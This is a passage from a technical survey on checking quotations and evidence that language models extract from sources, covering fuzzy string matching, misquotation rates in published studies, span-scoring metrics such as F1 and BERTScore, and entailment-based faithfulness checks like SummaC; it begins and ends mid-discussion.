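A similarity threshold is a proportion, so it allows more edits in longer passages. In a 500-character paragraph, an 80% threshold allows 100 edited characters, and dropping "not" and its space still leaves a similarity of 0.99. Formatting can lower the similarity even when the words are the same. If the report prints output A in capitals, as a heading might, 42 of the 52 characters differ and the similarity is 0.19. Software should therefore normalise the text before measuring distance, even if it then accepts inexact matches.

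Fuzzy matching is better at finding where a quotation probably came from than at verifying the quotation. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) uses it to locate quotations for a podcast made from speeches in the US Congress. The quotations come from the official record, but the software has to find them in an automatic transcript of the audio, where "U.S." may appear as "United States". RapidFuzz, a string-matching library, first narrows the transcript to a short excerpt, and a language model then picks out the passage.

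In a test with deliberately altered quotations and a transcript of about 2,800 sentences, this raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points compared with giving the model the whole transcript. The average cost of a correct answer fell from about 5.5 cents to less than half a cent. For verbatim quotations, McCammon recommends ordinary string matching without a model.

Once software has found the likely passage, it can list the words that differ. For output B, the list has one entry, "not". A short set of rules could then flag any difference in a negation, number or name for human review and ignore differences in spacing. This would catch B, which a similarity score cannot do.

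### How one system scores a quotation

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete fuzzy-matching rule. The system checks whether the contributions claimed in research papers are original. A language model compares each claimed contribution with earlier papers. To report that an earlier paper undermines the claim, the model must quote both papers. If the software cannot verify the quotations, it changes the verdict to "cannot refute".

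The matcher splits the texts into tokens, converts them to lower case and strips punctuation from their ends. It then looks for anchors, which are pieces of the quotation at least 20 characters long. An anchor counts as matched if at least 60% of it agrees with the source. If *c* is the average coverage of the matched anchors and *h* is the share of all anchors that matched, then

confidence = 0.7*c* + 0.3*h*

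The software halves this figure if consecutive matched anchors are more than 300 tokens apart. It treats a quotation as verified if the confidence exceeds 0.6.

Since *c* and *h* cannot exceed 1, a halved score is at most 0.5, which is too low to pass. Any quotation assembled from distant parts of a paper therefore fails. GRACE is less strict about assembled fragments.

The rule is lenient in other respects. Output B shares 8 tokens with the source sentence, which has 9, so 2*M*/*T* is 16/17, or 0.94. If B forms a single anchor and the software uses that ratio as its coverage, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 = 0.96.

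Because the published formula averages coverage only over the anchors that matched, it can count a quotation as verified when three-quarters of it is invented. For example, if one of four anchors is copied perfectly and the other three are invented, *c* is 1, *h* is 0.25, and the confidence is 0.775. Averaging coverage over all four anchors would lower the confidence to 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues say they would rather miss a genuine overlap than wrongly accuse a paper of being unoriginal, so their system drops an accusation if it can't verify the quotation. This is a sensible policy, but its strictness depends on how strictly the matcher compares quotations with the source. They have applied the system to more than 500 conference submissions and plan to compare its verdicts with expert assessments in future work.

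### How often models misquote

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) counted misquotations in answers to veterinary questions. Six models answered 67 questions based on real queries to a commercial service, and were given up to ten retrieved research articles per question. Each model had to support its statements with excerpts and give the article and line numbers for each excerpt. The 402 answers contained 12,653 excerpts.

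String matching sorted most of the excerpts. In this study, a "fuzzy" match allows an ellipsis but no altered characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified the excerpts that still did not match as formatting differences, faithful paraphrases or fabrications. The table gives percentages of each model's excerpts, and each column from left to right adds a tolerance. The last column instead gives the percentage that remains after faithful paraphrases are also counted.

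| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Ellipses allowed | Anywhere in the article | Formatting ignored | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 95.6 | 96.5 | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 96.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 96.5 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 48.9 | 59.5 | 62.2 | 14.5 |

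The choice of matching rule changes the ranking. GPT-5.4 ranks fourth when only exact matches count and second when excerpts shortened with ellipses also count, because it shortens its excerpts far more often than the other models. An exact search would have grouped nearly one in five of its excerpts with invented text, although under 1% were invented.

Mistral Small 4 paraphrased about 23% of its excerpts and fabricated more than 14%. The other five models rarely fabricated excerpts, and formatting and paraphrase explain most of their failures. Even a faithful paraphrase is a fault when it is presented as an excerpt.

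The smallest figures in the last column are less certain than they look. When Kartáč and colleagues labelled 100 unmatched excerpts by hand, the classifier agreed with their labels on 89 and found 84% of the 19 fabrications. Gemini 3.1 Pro also classified its own failures, though it had only about 40. Several of the six models now have successors.

As a control, GRACE also tested models that could not see the source. Its researchers trained a small model on the dataset and gave it 195 questions about statutes it had not seen in training. With the statute in its input, the model produced 344 quotations, of which 68.9% matched exactly or after collapsing spaces. Including the looser matching tiers raised this to 80.2%, or about 39 more quotations. Without the statute, the model still produced 273 quotations, because training had taught it to quote even when it had no source, and 83.2% of them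 were unsupported.

With the statute supplied, the same model before training had a nearly identical match rate of 78.9%, but it produced only 57 quotations, a sixth as many. The match rate doesn't measure how often a model supplies evidence, so the number of quotations should be reported with it.

### When the parser is at fault

A match can also fail because of the software that converted the document to text. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts, each with a supporting passage, from 2,000 climate papers. The model read the PDFs directly, but the researchers checked the passages against text produced by a separate program, using RapidFuzz to measure similarity.

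The researchers counted passages that failed the check as hallucinations. These made up 7.7% of the passages at a threshold of 80%, 6.8% at 75% and 6.1% at 70%. Leaving out passages that described tables and figures lowered the rates to 1.4%, 1.0% and 0.6%. Most of the apparent hallucinations thus came from tables and figures, which the model and the conversion program had rendered differently.

The check also rejected many facts that a judge model had rated correct, about 835 of the 1,014 it rejected in the full pipeline. One rejected fact, which the researchers call plausible, was that a weather forecasting system has 137 model levels. The check rejected it because the passage offered as evidence did not match the converted text closely enough. Removing the check let in 845 more facts and left the share rated correct at 98.96%.

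The string check is still necessary because the judge was given only the extracted fact and its supporting passage, not the paper. If a model had invented both, and they agreed with each other, the judge would have rated the fact correct. The string check confirms that the passage appears in the paper, and Acharya and colleagues rightly describe its contribution as traceability.

For climate model names, they use exact or rule-based matching instead of loose matching, because ACCESS-ESM1 and ACCESS-ESM1.5 are different models. Their names have an edit similarity of 0.85, which would pass an 80% threshold.

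Qiao and Dick (2026), in *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs*, extracted specifications from 20 hardware datasheets and compared their own step-by-step system with a single prompt that asked GPT-5.4 to do everything at once. They avoided the parsing problem by giving both the same converted text and searching that text for the quotations. A mismatch could then only mean that the model had changed the words.

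### From a quotation to a record

An extracted fact in a database is usually derived from a quotation, and each step of the derivation can go wrong. *FIRME* (Zhang, Gao and Shiao, 2026) describes a system at the investment company Vanguard that records which products and topics investors discuss. It checks the link from the document to a quoted passage, then from the passage to the words that name a product or topic, and then from those words to a standard name. For example, the system records "Vanguard S&P 500 ETF" as VOO.

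A string search checks whether the quotation occurs in the document. A looser comparison then checks whether the raw name occurs in the quotation, requiring 70% of the name's tokens to overlap. If that fails because the name is a paraphrase, a language model makes the comparison instead. Finally, a judge model decides whether the standard name means the same as the raw one. A record counts as hallucinated if its quotation is missing from the document or its raw name is missing from the quotation. Errors in the standard name count toward a separate rate.

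Scoring hallucinations and naming errors separately showed a difference between models that checking only the quotations would have missed. On about 1,300 investor calls, Claude Opus 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 3.3% and a naming error rate of 3.2%. On 297 earnings calls by large US companies, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini had a slightly lower hallucination rate than Opus 4.6 (5.9% against 7.4%), but it assigned the wrong standard name 22.2% of the time, against 2.8% for Opus 4.6.

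None of these tests checks the relation. Suppose a system reads the trial report and stores the record "drug, reduces, mortality in older patients", with output A as its quotation. The quotation is in the document, the phrase "mortality in older patients" is in the quotation, and the standard name may be correct, so the record can pass every test while stating the opposite of what the trial found. Zhang, Gao and Shiao acknowledge that their checks do not separately assess whether the text supports the relation or its direction.

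Qiao and Dick add a check that the quoted text appears in the source. For the single-prompt method, the model had to return the exact supporting text for every specification. Software searched the datasheet for that text and immediately failed any specification whose text was missing. If the text was there, a language model judged whether it supported the specification, including its value and conditions. Searching first makes sense because the judge may well find that an invented quotation supports the claim.

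By this measure, 76.1% of the single-prompt specifications were faithful, compared with 98.8% for the step-by-step system. The two figures come from slightly different tests. The step-by-step system keeps the datasheet section that each specification came from, so it generates no quotation that could fail the string search. Its judge also sees that whole section, so it has more text that might support the specification. Some of the 23-point gap therefore reflects misquoted evidence for specifications that may have been right.

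### Letting software do the copying

All these checks look for errors after a model has written something. Alternatively, the model can return a position, such as a sentence number, and ordinary software can copy the text. Qiao and Dick apply the same principle to editing because they noticed that models alter data when asked to write it out again. When their system cleans up its records, the model returns only an instruction to merge, rename or keep a record, and a program carries it out on the stored data. This prevents the model from altering a value after extraction, but it doesn't correct mistakes made during extraction.

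Models can also give the wrong position for a passage. In McCammon's tests, models had to return a passage's start and end times, and some missed by exactly one sentence. This happened in 12% to 16% of cases when the transcript was in its original data format and the question came after it. Putting the question first and each sentence before its times cut the rate to about 5%. McCammon tested models from 2025, but the veterinary study found similar errors in newer ones. About 7% of DeepSeek V3.2's excerpts had the right words but the wrong line numbers. Software that printed the cited lines would have shown real text from the article, but not the excerpt the model had extracted.

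VerbatimRAG, a system that Recski and colleagues applied to research papers, answers questions with text copied from its sources. It retrieves passages that may answer a question, marks the relevant parts and returns only those parts. Either the small token classifier described earlier or a prompted language model does the marking, though the language model may still rewrite what it is supposed to copy.

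To turn token labels into readable spans, Recski and colleagues drop spans shorter than 10 characters and join neighbouring spans that are at most 20 characters apart. If the classifier marks "The drug did" and "reduce mortality in older patients" but misses the "not" between them, the joining rule restores it, since the gap is only five characters. If the classifier marks only the second span, the "not" is left out, and copying the source text exactly cannot prevent this selection error.

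The guarantee also covers only the converted text. The conversion program that Recski and colleagues used replaces figures and some formulas with placeholders, so the system cannot quote them. If a conversion error changes a word, the system will copy the error.

Restricted decoding gives a similar guarantee while the model is still writing. The method of Semin and colleagues limits what may follow an opening quotation mark. If each word of the trial report counts as one token, the model may follow "The" with "trial" or "drug", because the source contains both sequences. After "The drug did", it may only write "not" or close the quotation, so it cannot write output B as one quotation, however high it scores "reduce".

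The model can still close the quotation after "did" and open another at "reduce", or start at "reduce". The text outside the quotation marks also remains unrestricted. Another problem arises if the model begins a quotation with the wrong words. Once those words match only one passage, it has to continue with that passage or stop, even if it was going to quote a different one.

When developers can't change the decoder, they can use software to correct a quotation afterwards by finding the closest passage in the source and substituting it. Google's open-source library LangExtract does the first step by aligning each of the model's extractions with the source and recording its start and end positions. It tries a fuzzy match if an exact one fails. An application can do the second step by printing the source text at those positions instead of the model's string.

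Repair would turn output B into output A, because A is the nearest sentence in the source. The reader would then see a correct quotation, perhaps in an answer that recommends the drug to older patients. Correcting the quotation this way hides the evidence that the model misread the source. It is safer to record every substitution and to recheck the surrounding answer whenever the repair changes a negation, a number or a name.

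Citation interfaces avoid altered quotations by returning pointers to the source alongside the answer. Anthropic introduced Citations for its Claude models in January 2025. It divides a document into sentences or other blocks and links statements in the answer to the locations of the passages they are based on, such as character positions in plain text or page numbers in a PDF. The interface takes the cited text from the document itself, so the model does not have to retype it.

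A valid pointer guarantees that the passage exists, but not that it supports the statement. A model could write output C, "Death rates in older patients were unchanged", and point to the sentence saying that the drug did not reduce mortality. The citation would be genuine, but the claim would go beyond it. The pointer still helps because the reader can click through to the source sentence, but someone has to do that and compare the two. Context can also be lost if the interface shows too little of the source, since a pointer to a few characters may omit the "not" that a pointer to the whole sentence would keep.

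## Scoring whether the right passages were extracted

Suppose someone asks a model to extract evidence from the three-sentence trial report on whether the drug saved lives, and the model returns "Two participants withdrew because of nausea." A string search finds that exact sentence in the report, but the sentence is irrelevant to the question. Researchers therefore also compare the model's spans with gold spans, which are the passages that people highlighted in the same text.

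### Counting shared words

The simplest comparison counts words. Precision is the share of the extracted words that lie inside a gold span, and recall is the share of the gold words that the model extracted. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either figure is low. If the gold span is the nine-word output A, "The drug did not reduce mortality in older patients", five possible extractions score as follows.

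| Extracted text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gold sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The gold sentence and the one about nausea | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| "reduce mortality in older patients" | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| "mortality" | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Only the sentence about nausea | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fragment "reduce mortality in older patients" reverses the finding, yet it scores almost as well as an extraction whose only fault is an extra sentence. Omitting "not" lowers the score no more than omitting "the", because every word has the same weight.

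The count should use positions in the source, not just words. A scorer that only checks which words two texts share ignores word order. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives an example in which the reference is "The cat sat on a mat", and overlap scores are typically higher for "The mat sat on a cat" than for "My cat sat on a rug". *SOPO* (2026), which scores detectors that mark unsupported stretches of an answer, avoids this by treating each span as a set of character positions and applying the same three formulas to the sets. With generative extraction, software must first find each passage's position in the source, and a passage that the model made up has no position there.

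Other scores count whole spans. Exact span matching counts a span only if both its ends are right. Recski and colleagues show how harsh this can be with an example in which an annotator highlights two 45-character stretches of a 100-character passage, separated by a 10-character gap. A system that returns all 100 characters gets zero for both span precision and span recall, although its word precision is about 0.9 and its word recall is 1.

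Relaxed span matching instead accepts any overlap, even one token. The same system then scores 1 for both precision and recall, but so does a system that returns only the word "mortality" from the trial report, since that word overlaps the gold sentence. A relaxed score shows whether the system found the right places but gives little information about how much text it extracted from them.

### Evidence for an assigned risk level

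The 2024 shared task of the Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych) used a more elaborate score. In a shared task, teams work on the same data and the organisers score the results. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the task, which used 162 posts by 125 users of a Reddit forum about suicidal thoughts. Experts had assigned each user a low, moderate or high risk of suicide. The teams' models had to extract the passages that supported the assigned level, and then summarise the evidence for each user.

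Two graduate students in clinical psychology marked the gold spans after two rounds of supervised training. On the 13 posts that both labelled, their relaxed F1 was 0.96, so they nearly always highlighted overlapping passages, though not necessarily the same words. The teams saw only one worked example. To protect the users, the organisers barred the teams from sending posts to outside services, so they ran open models on their own machines. Just over half of the submissions used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the results reflect small models from early 2024. Chim and colleagues warn that the extracted passages do not explain a person's risk and that a human expert would have to review them.

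The main score was a form of recall. If *E* is the set of gold spans for a user and *H* the set of spans the model extracted, then

Recall = (1/|*E*|) Σ max *R*(*e*, *h*)

where the sum runs over the gold spans *e*, and the maximum is over the extracted spans *h*. In words, the scorer finds the most similar extracted span for each gold span and averages these best similarities. If a user has two gold spans, with best similarities of 0.95 and 0.85, the recall is 0.90.

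The similarity *R* comes from BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed to judge machine translations and image captions. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar they are, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each token in the gold span, BERTScore takes the highest cosine with any token in the extracted span, then averages these values to get *R*. Averaging over the extracted tokens instead gives a precision.

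This recall has an obvious loophole, because a model that extracts an entire post will include every gold span in it. Chim and colleagues therefore also report a weighted recall. If the extracted spans contain more tokens in total than the gold spans, they multiply the recall by

*w* = gold tokens / extracted tokens

With 20 gold tokens and 80 extracted tokens, *w* is 0.25, and a recall of 0.90 falls to 0.225. Shorter extractions incur no penalty beyond the recall they lose.

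Applying the weight nearly reversed the ranking. Among the 15 teams' best submissions by recall, SophiaADS came first with 0.944, but its weighted recall was 0.489, the third lowest. It had relied mainly on a classifier that picks out whole sentences, which are often longer than the phrases a person would highlight. SCALAR-NITK came twelfth with 0.886 but had the highest weighted recall, 0.784. MHNLP's score fell from 0.910 to 0.197 when weighted, which suggests that it typically extracted several times as much text as the annotators had.

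The excess should have lowered precision noticeably, but precision ranged only from 0.888 for MHNLP to 0.917 for the best team. One reason is that raw BERTScore values occupy a much narrower range than cosines could, as Zhang and colleagues observed. They recommended rescaling the scores, using the average score *b* of randomly paired sentences as a baseline and replacing each score *R* with (*R* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If *b* were 0.85, a raw score of 0.944 would become 0.63 and a raw score of 0.886 would become 0.24. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, but it shows more clearly how far a score is above what unrelated text would get.

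### Exact quotes from models that rewrite

The 2024 task required exact quotes, but the models sometimes invented text and also corrected typing errors, which are common in forum posts. Most teams therefore aligned the output with the posts afterwards. The team Xinhai, for instance, used text patterns and a search for phrases with similar meanings to make sure every span it submitted came from a post.

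Two teams, CSIRO and SBC, restricted the output with a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings a model may write. SBC's grammar, written in Backus-Naur form (a standard notation), required the words of an extract to appear in the same order as in the post.

Aligning extracted quotes with the source text can lose evidence. *Using Large Language Models (LLMs) to Extract Evidence from Pre-Annotated Social Media* (AlHamed, Ive and Specia, 2024) reports that a Llama 2 model corrected the spelling in the quotes it extracted. Errors at the validity check before submission then left some posts with empty quotes, and the deadline was too close to fix them. Recall was 0.577, the lowest of any team, but 0.887 on the posts that kept their quotes. The difference of 0.31 reflects how the software handled spelling rather than whether the model found the right passages.

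AlHamed and colleagues also searched the posts for a list of words associated with suicide and depression, and added each match along with the two words on either side. These five-word windows are verbatim, but matching words from a list ignores what the sentence asserts, and such a narrow window can easily cut off a negation.

### Why an embedding score can reward invented wording

BERTScore did not enforce the rule about exact quotes, because it compares the extracted span with the gold span and not with the post. Zhang and colleagues designed it to give credit for paraphrase. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", older scores based on shared words give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", and BERTScore was meant to correct that. Crediting paraphrase is useful in translation, where many wordings are equally good, but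 in extraction it means a model could write a sentence that appears nowhere in the post and still earn a high score, as long as its meaning is close to that of a highlighted passage.

An extraction can also score high when its meaning differs from that of the gold span. If the gold span is output A and the model returns output B, which lacks the "not", eight of the nine gold tokens have a nearly identical match. Suppose, for illustration, that those eight each have a similarity of 0.98 and the closest match for "not" has 0.60. The recall is then (8 × 0.98 + 0.60)/9, or 0.94, about the same as the winning score in 2024, because one token can have little effect on an average.

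*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the same weakness in how BERTScore compares numbers. BERTScore gave a similarity of 0.97 to two sentences that differed only in whether a company's revenue rose by 2% or 20%. It also scored a 4% rise as more similar to a 40% rise (0.976) than to a 3.56% rise (0.964). The tokeniser splits "3.56" into three pieces, so the model never handles it as one quantity, while "4" closely matches "40".

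BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to numbers. Huang and colleagues made nine variants of a sentence by randomly altering a number in it, and BERTScore ranked the numerically closest variant above the most distant one in 92% of cases. When they compared subtler changes across different sentences, it was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. These tests used two older embedding models, and a newer one might do better. Extraction doesn't need to rely on BERTScore for this, because a string search against the post will catch a changed number.

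### A summary score that counts silence as agreement

For the summaries, the organisers compared each sentence with an expert's summary of the same user, using an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They defined consistency as the absence of contradiction. For a submitted summary *S* and an expert summary *G*,

Consistency = (1/(|*S*| × |*G*|)) Σ Σ (1 − *p*(contradiction))

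where the sums run over every pairing of a submitted sentence with an expert sentence, and *p* is the model's probability that the submitted sentence contradicts the expert's.

Under this definition, output D, "Nausea is a common side effect of many medicines", would pass easily. Suppose the three sentences of the trial report are used in place of the expert summary. D contradicts none of them, so the probabilities might all be 0.01, which gives a consistency of 0.99. On these figures, a summary made up only of such remarks would score higher than the best team in the 2024 task (0.979) without reporting anything about the trial.

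Output B does worse. If its probability of contradicting the mortality sentence is 0.98 and the other two probabilities are 0.01, its consistency is 0.67. Averaging over all pairings reduces the penalty for even this blatant error, because B doesn't contradict the sentences about enrolment and nausea. Chim and colleagues therefore added a contradiction score, which takes the highest probability of contradiction for each submitted sentence and averages those. B gets 0.98 and D gets 0.01, with lower being better. This score exposes B's error much more clearly, but neither score penalizes an unsupported addition. Neither score uses the posts, so a detail that the expert left out and the model got wrong can also go unpenalized.

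### What changed in 2025

The next year's task widened the search from signs of suicide risk to signs of how a person was coping. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams had to extract passages that showed adaptive or maladaptive states, which are patterns of feeling, behaviour, thought and desire that help or hinder a person. Teams also had to rate well-being from 1 to 10 and summarise both single posts and whole timelines. This time they received 343 annotated posts from 30 timelines as training data, and the test set had 94 posts from 10 other timelines.

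The evidence score was still BERTScore recall, now rescaled, with a length-weighted score reported alongside it. Tseriotou and colleagues put recall ahead of precision because they considered missing evidence worse than supplying too much. The annotators had also marked only the most salient passage for each element of a state, so a model that chose another valid passage would unfairly lose precision.

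The organisers also checked whether the extracted evidence supports the summary of a post. For each extracted span, the entailment model finds the summary sentence that the span most strongly supports, and the score is the average of these entailment probabilities. Because the score averages over spans rather than summary sentences, it mostly measures how much of the evidence the summary reflects, and adding output D to a summary could not lower it.

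The best team, uOttawa, had a recall of 0.64. Because of rescaling, this can't be compared with the previous year's 0.944, but it can be compared with agreement between the annotators. On 23 posts that both annotators had labelled, their relaxed F1 was 0.56, far below the 0.96 of 2024. When the organisers scored one annotator's spans against the other's, the rescaled recall was 0.469. Tseriotou and colleagues describe such agreement as an upper bound on what systems can achieve, but seven of the 14 teams clearly exceeded it. Span length does not fully explain this, since uOttawa's weighted recall was also higher than the annotators', at 0.50 against 0.387. However, the system and annotator scores come from different sets of posts, and a system that has learned from many examples may make typical choices that match each annotator better than the annotators match each other. A score above human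 agreement on this task is weak evidence that a system selects passages better than a clinician would.

In 2026 the organisers dropped span extraction. Models now identify which states and elements a post expresses, detect moments of change and summarise how the change came about (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task*). Consistency is still used as a measure. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) reports it for the team's summaries, alongside contradiction and two recall scores, one based on shared words and the other on BERTScore.

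### A hundred passages from research papers

The ACL-Verbatim benchmark also scores extractions by counting words. Recski and colleagues took 20 queries, retrieved five passages for each from a collection of computational linguistics papers, and highlighted any text that helped answer the query. Of the 100 query-passage pairs, 47 contained relevant text, with 78 highlighted passages, or "gold spans", in total. The other 53 contained none, so the correct response was to extract nothing.

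Their classifier, which has only 150 million parameters, achieved a word F1 of 53.6. GLM-5, the best language model tested, reached 48.7. The comparison included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it does not show what the strongest current systems can do. The table adds two stricter measures. Containment is the share of extracted spans that lie wholly inside a gold span, and coverage is the share of gold spans that the extraction includes in full. All figures are percentages.

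| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Containment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 27.3 | 35.9 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Small, prompted to select broadly | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 27.7 | 48.7 |

Each system is ahead on at least one measure. The classifier leads in F1 because of its precision, much of which comes from returning nothing when a passage is irrelevant. It returned nothing for 60 of the 100 passages, while Mistral Small returned nothing for 35 and so must have extracted text from at least 18 irrelevant ones. Someone who wants a short answer with little irrelevant text would choose the classifier, but a researcher who must not miss anything and doesn't mind reading more might prefer Mistral Small.

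The classifier learned from labels that another language model, Qwen 3.6 35B, produced for about 21,000 query-passage pairs. It outscored Qwen on the benchmark, where Qwen had an F1 of 46.7 with the same prompt.

A lead of five points on 100 pairs is weak evidence. The pairs come from 20 queries, so one unusual query affects five of them. Language models wrote the queries, and the researchers highlighted the passages themselves. They say the difficulty of the task limited their ability to measure agreement between annotators or to settle differences rigorously, so we don't know what F1 a second careful reader would get.

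That reader might well choose differently. For a query about when a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, should treat two sequences as equivalent, the annotators cut one passage from 4,700 characters to a single sentence of 92, but kept 1,447 of the 1,902 characters in another. Both choices may be reasonable, but so might a longer extract from the first passage and a shorter one from the second. Even the trial report leaves room for disagreement. Asked what it says about the drug's effects, one reader might highlight only the mortality sentence and another might add the withdrawals. Scoring one reader against the other gives an F1 of 0.75, though neither has made a mistake.

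Some newer benchmarks save labour by having models choose the gold spans. For most of its datasets, *UniCoRn* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a question, its correct answer and the document, and had them copy the supporting passages. Software rejected any passage that did not match the document, and people validated the results. This makes larger test sets practical, but a high score partly measures agreement with those two models' choices.

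### Selection and faithfulness

Word-level precision, recall and F1 measure whether a model selected the right passages, as do relaxed matching, containment and coverage. They don't measure faithfulness to the source, because a classifier that copies text by position never misquotes it, whether its F1 is 53.6 or 5. Agreement with human highlights is also closer to a test of whether an explanation is plausible than of what the model used to reach its answer.

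BERTScore recall also measures selection, but less cleanly, because it can credit words that are not in the source. The length weight corrects only for how much text a system selects. Consistency and contradiction are the CLPsych scores that come closest to measuring faithfulness, but they detect only conflict, and they compare the output with an expert's summary instead of the source.

A generative extractor needs both an F1 score and the share of its extracted words that are in unmatched spans, which are spans a string search cannot find in the source. Suppose a model extracts 20 words for a query with 16 gold words. Twelve of the extracted words are in the gold spans, five are elsewhere in the source, and three are in an unmatched span. Counting those three as extracted words with no overlap gives a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67. The unmatched share, 15%, should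 be reported with F1 because the five misplaced words and the three unmatched ones lower precision in the same way but need different fixes.

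## Checking whether the source supports a paraphrased claim

An extraction is at fault if it contains words that a string search cannot find in the source. A summary or explanation is supposed to use new words, so a checker has to compare meanings. Counting shared words is a poor substitute because it rates output B, which drops the "not", above output C, whose error is much milder.

Word counts also miss errors that leave nothing out. *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization* (Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi, 2026) describes a news story in which a woman followed a man called Lewis home and called the police, who then questioned him. A model's summary said that the woman questioned Lewis. The summary's important words all appear in the article, but it attributes the police's action to the woman.

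### Entailed, contradicted or neither

An entailment classifier takes two texts and returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the first text entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It learns from large collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. To check a claim, researchers put the source first and the claim second. The table gives invented probabilities for the four outputs, each paired with the most relevant sentence of the trial report.

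| Output | Entailed | Contradicted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The drug did not reduce mortality in older patients." | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| B: "The drug did reduce mortality in older patients." | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| C: "Death rates in older patients were unchanged." | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| D: "Nausea is a common side effect of many medicines." | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

A checker that rejects a claim only when the probability of contradiction is above 0.5 rejects B but passes the other three, including D. The CLPsych 2024 consistency score favoured statements like D for the same reason. A checker that requires a probability of entailment above 0.5 rejects both B and D, as a test of source faithfulness should.

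C narrowly passes the entailment rule. Another classifier might score it 0.45, and C would then fail, even if neither classifier were faulty. Classifiers learn how to interpret phrases like "did not reduce" from the people who labelled their training pairs, and people interpret such phrases differently.

### SummaC

The first attempts to check summaries with entailment classifiers performed poorly. In a 2020 test, a ready-made classifier was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to text length, since the classifiers had been trained on single sentences but researchers were giving them whole articles. In one example, a classifier gave a 0.91 probability that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence.

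SummaC instead compares every source sentence with every summary sentence. If *E*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, then

score = (1/*N*) Σ max *E*(*i*, *j*)

where the maximum is over the source sentences and the sum is over the summary sentences. In other words, each summary sentence gets the score of its best supporting source sentence, and the method averages these. In the example, the best scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the score to 0.985. A response made up of outputs A to D would score about 0.40 with the probabilities in the table.

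Laban and colleagues tested the method on six collections of human-labelled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. SummaC reached 72.1%, and a trained version that uses all of a sentence's scores instead of only the highest reached 74.4%. Using only the highest score is more fragile because one spuriously high score is enough to make an unsupported sentence pass.

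Both versions compare a summary sentence with one source sentence at a time, so they can fail when the summary sentence combines facts from several source sentences. "The trial enrolled 120 adults, two of whom withdrew because of nausea" is an accurate summary of the trial report, but neither the first nor the third sentence of the report entails all of it. Comparing two neighbouring source sentences at a time hardly changed the accuracy of the trained version (74.7%), and it would not help in this example because the sentence about mortality separates the two that are needed.

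### Comparing answers to questions

Question-answering methods avoid comparing sentences directly. One model writes questions based on the output, and another answers each question twice, once from the output and once from the source. If *Q* is the set of questions, the score is

score = (1/|*Q*|) Σ match(answer from output, answer from source)

where a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, or as something in between if the answers partly agree. FEQA, a method from 2020, takes its questions from the summary and so looks for unsupported content. Questions taken from the source look for omissions instead, and QuestEval (2021) uses both kinds.

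The result depends heavily on which questions the model writes. For output B, the model might write "What did the drug reduce in older patients?" The answer from B is "mortality", and a system that has to pick a phrase from the trial report would probably pick "mortality" too, so B would pass. The question "Did the drug reduce mortality in older patients?" would catch the error. For output D, the question "What is a common side effect of many medicines?" has only one plausible answer in the report, "nausea", so D could pass as well. C might wrongly fail if the comparison treats "death rates" and "mortality" as different answers.

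On the six collections, FEQA had a balanced accuracy of 58.7% and QuestEval 69.4%. FEQA processed 34 documents a minute and QuestEval 23, compared with more than 400 for SummaC. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, later compared question answering with asking a model directly whether a claim was true. Asking directly worked better because they could not control which questions the question-answering method generated.

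### Splitting the output into claims

FActScore itself is a method for scoring long answers. Min and colleagues found that about 40% of the sentences in biographies by an early version of ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information, so they chose a smaller unit, the atomic fact, which is a short statement containing one piece of information. If *A* is the list of atomic facts in a response *y*, and *K* is the reference text, then

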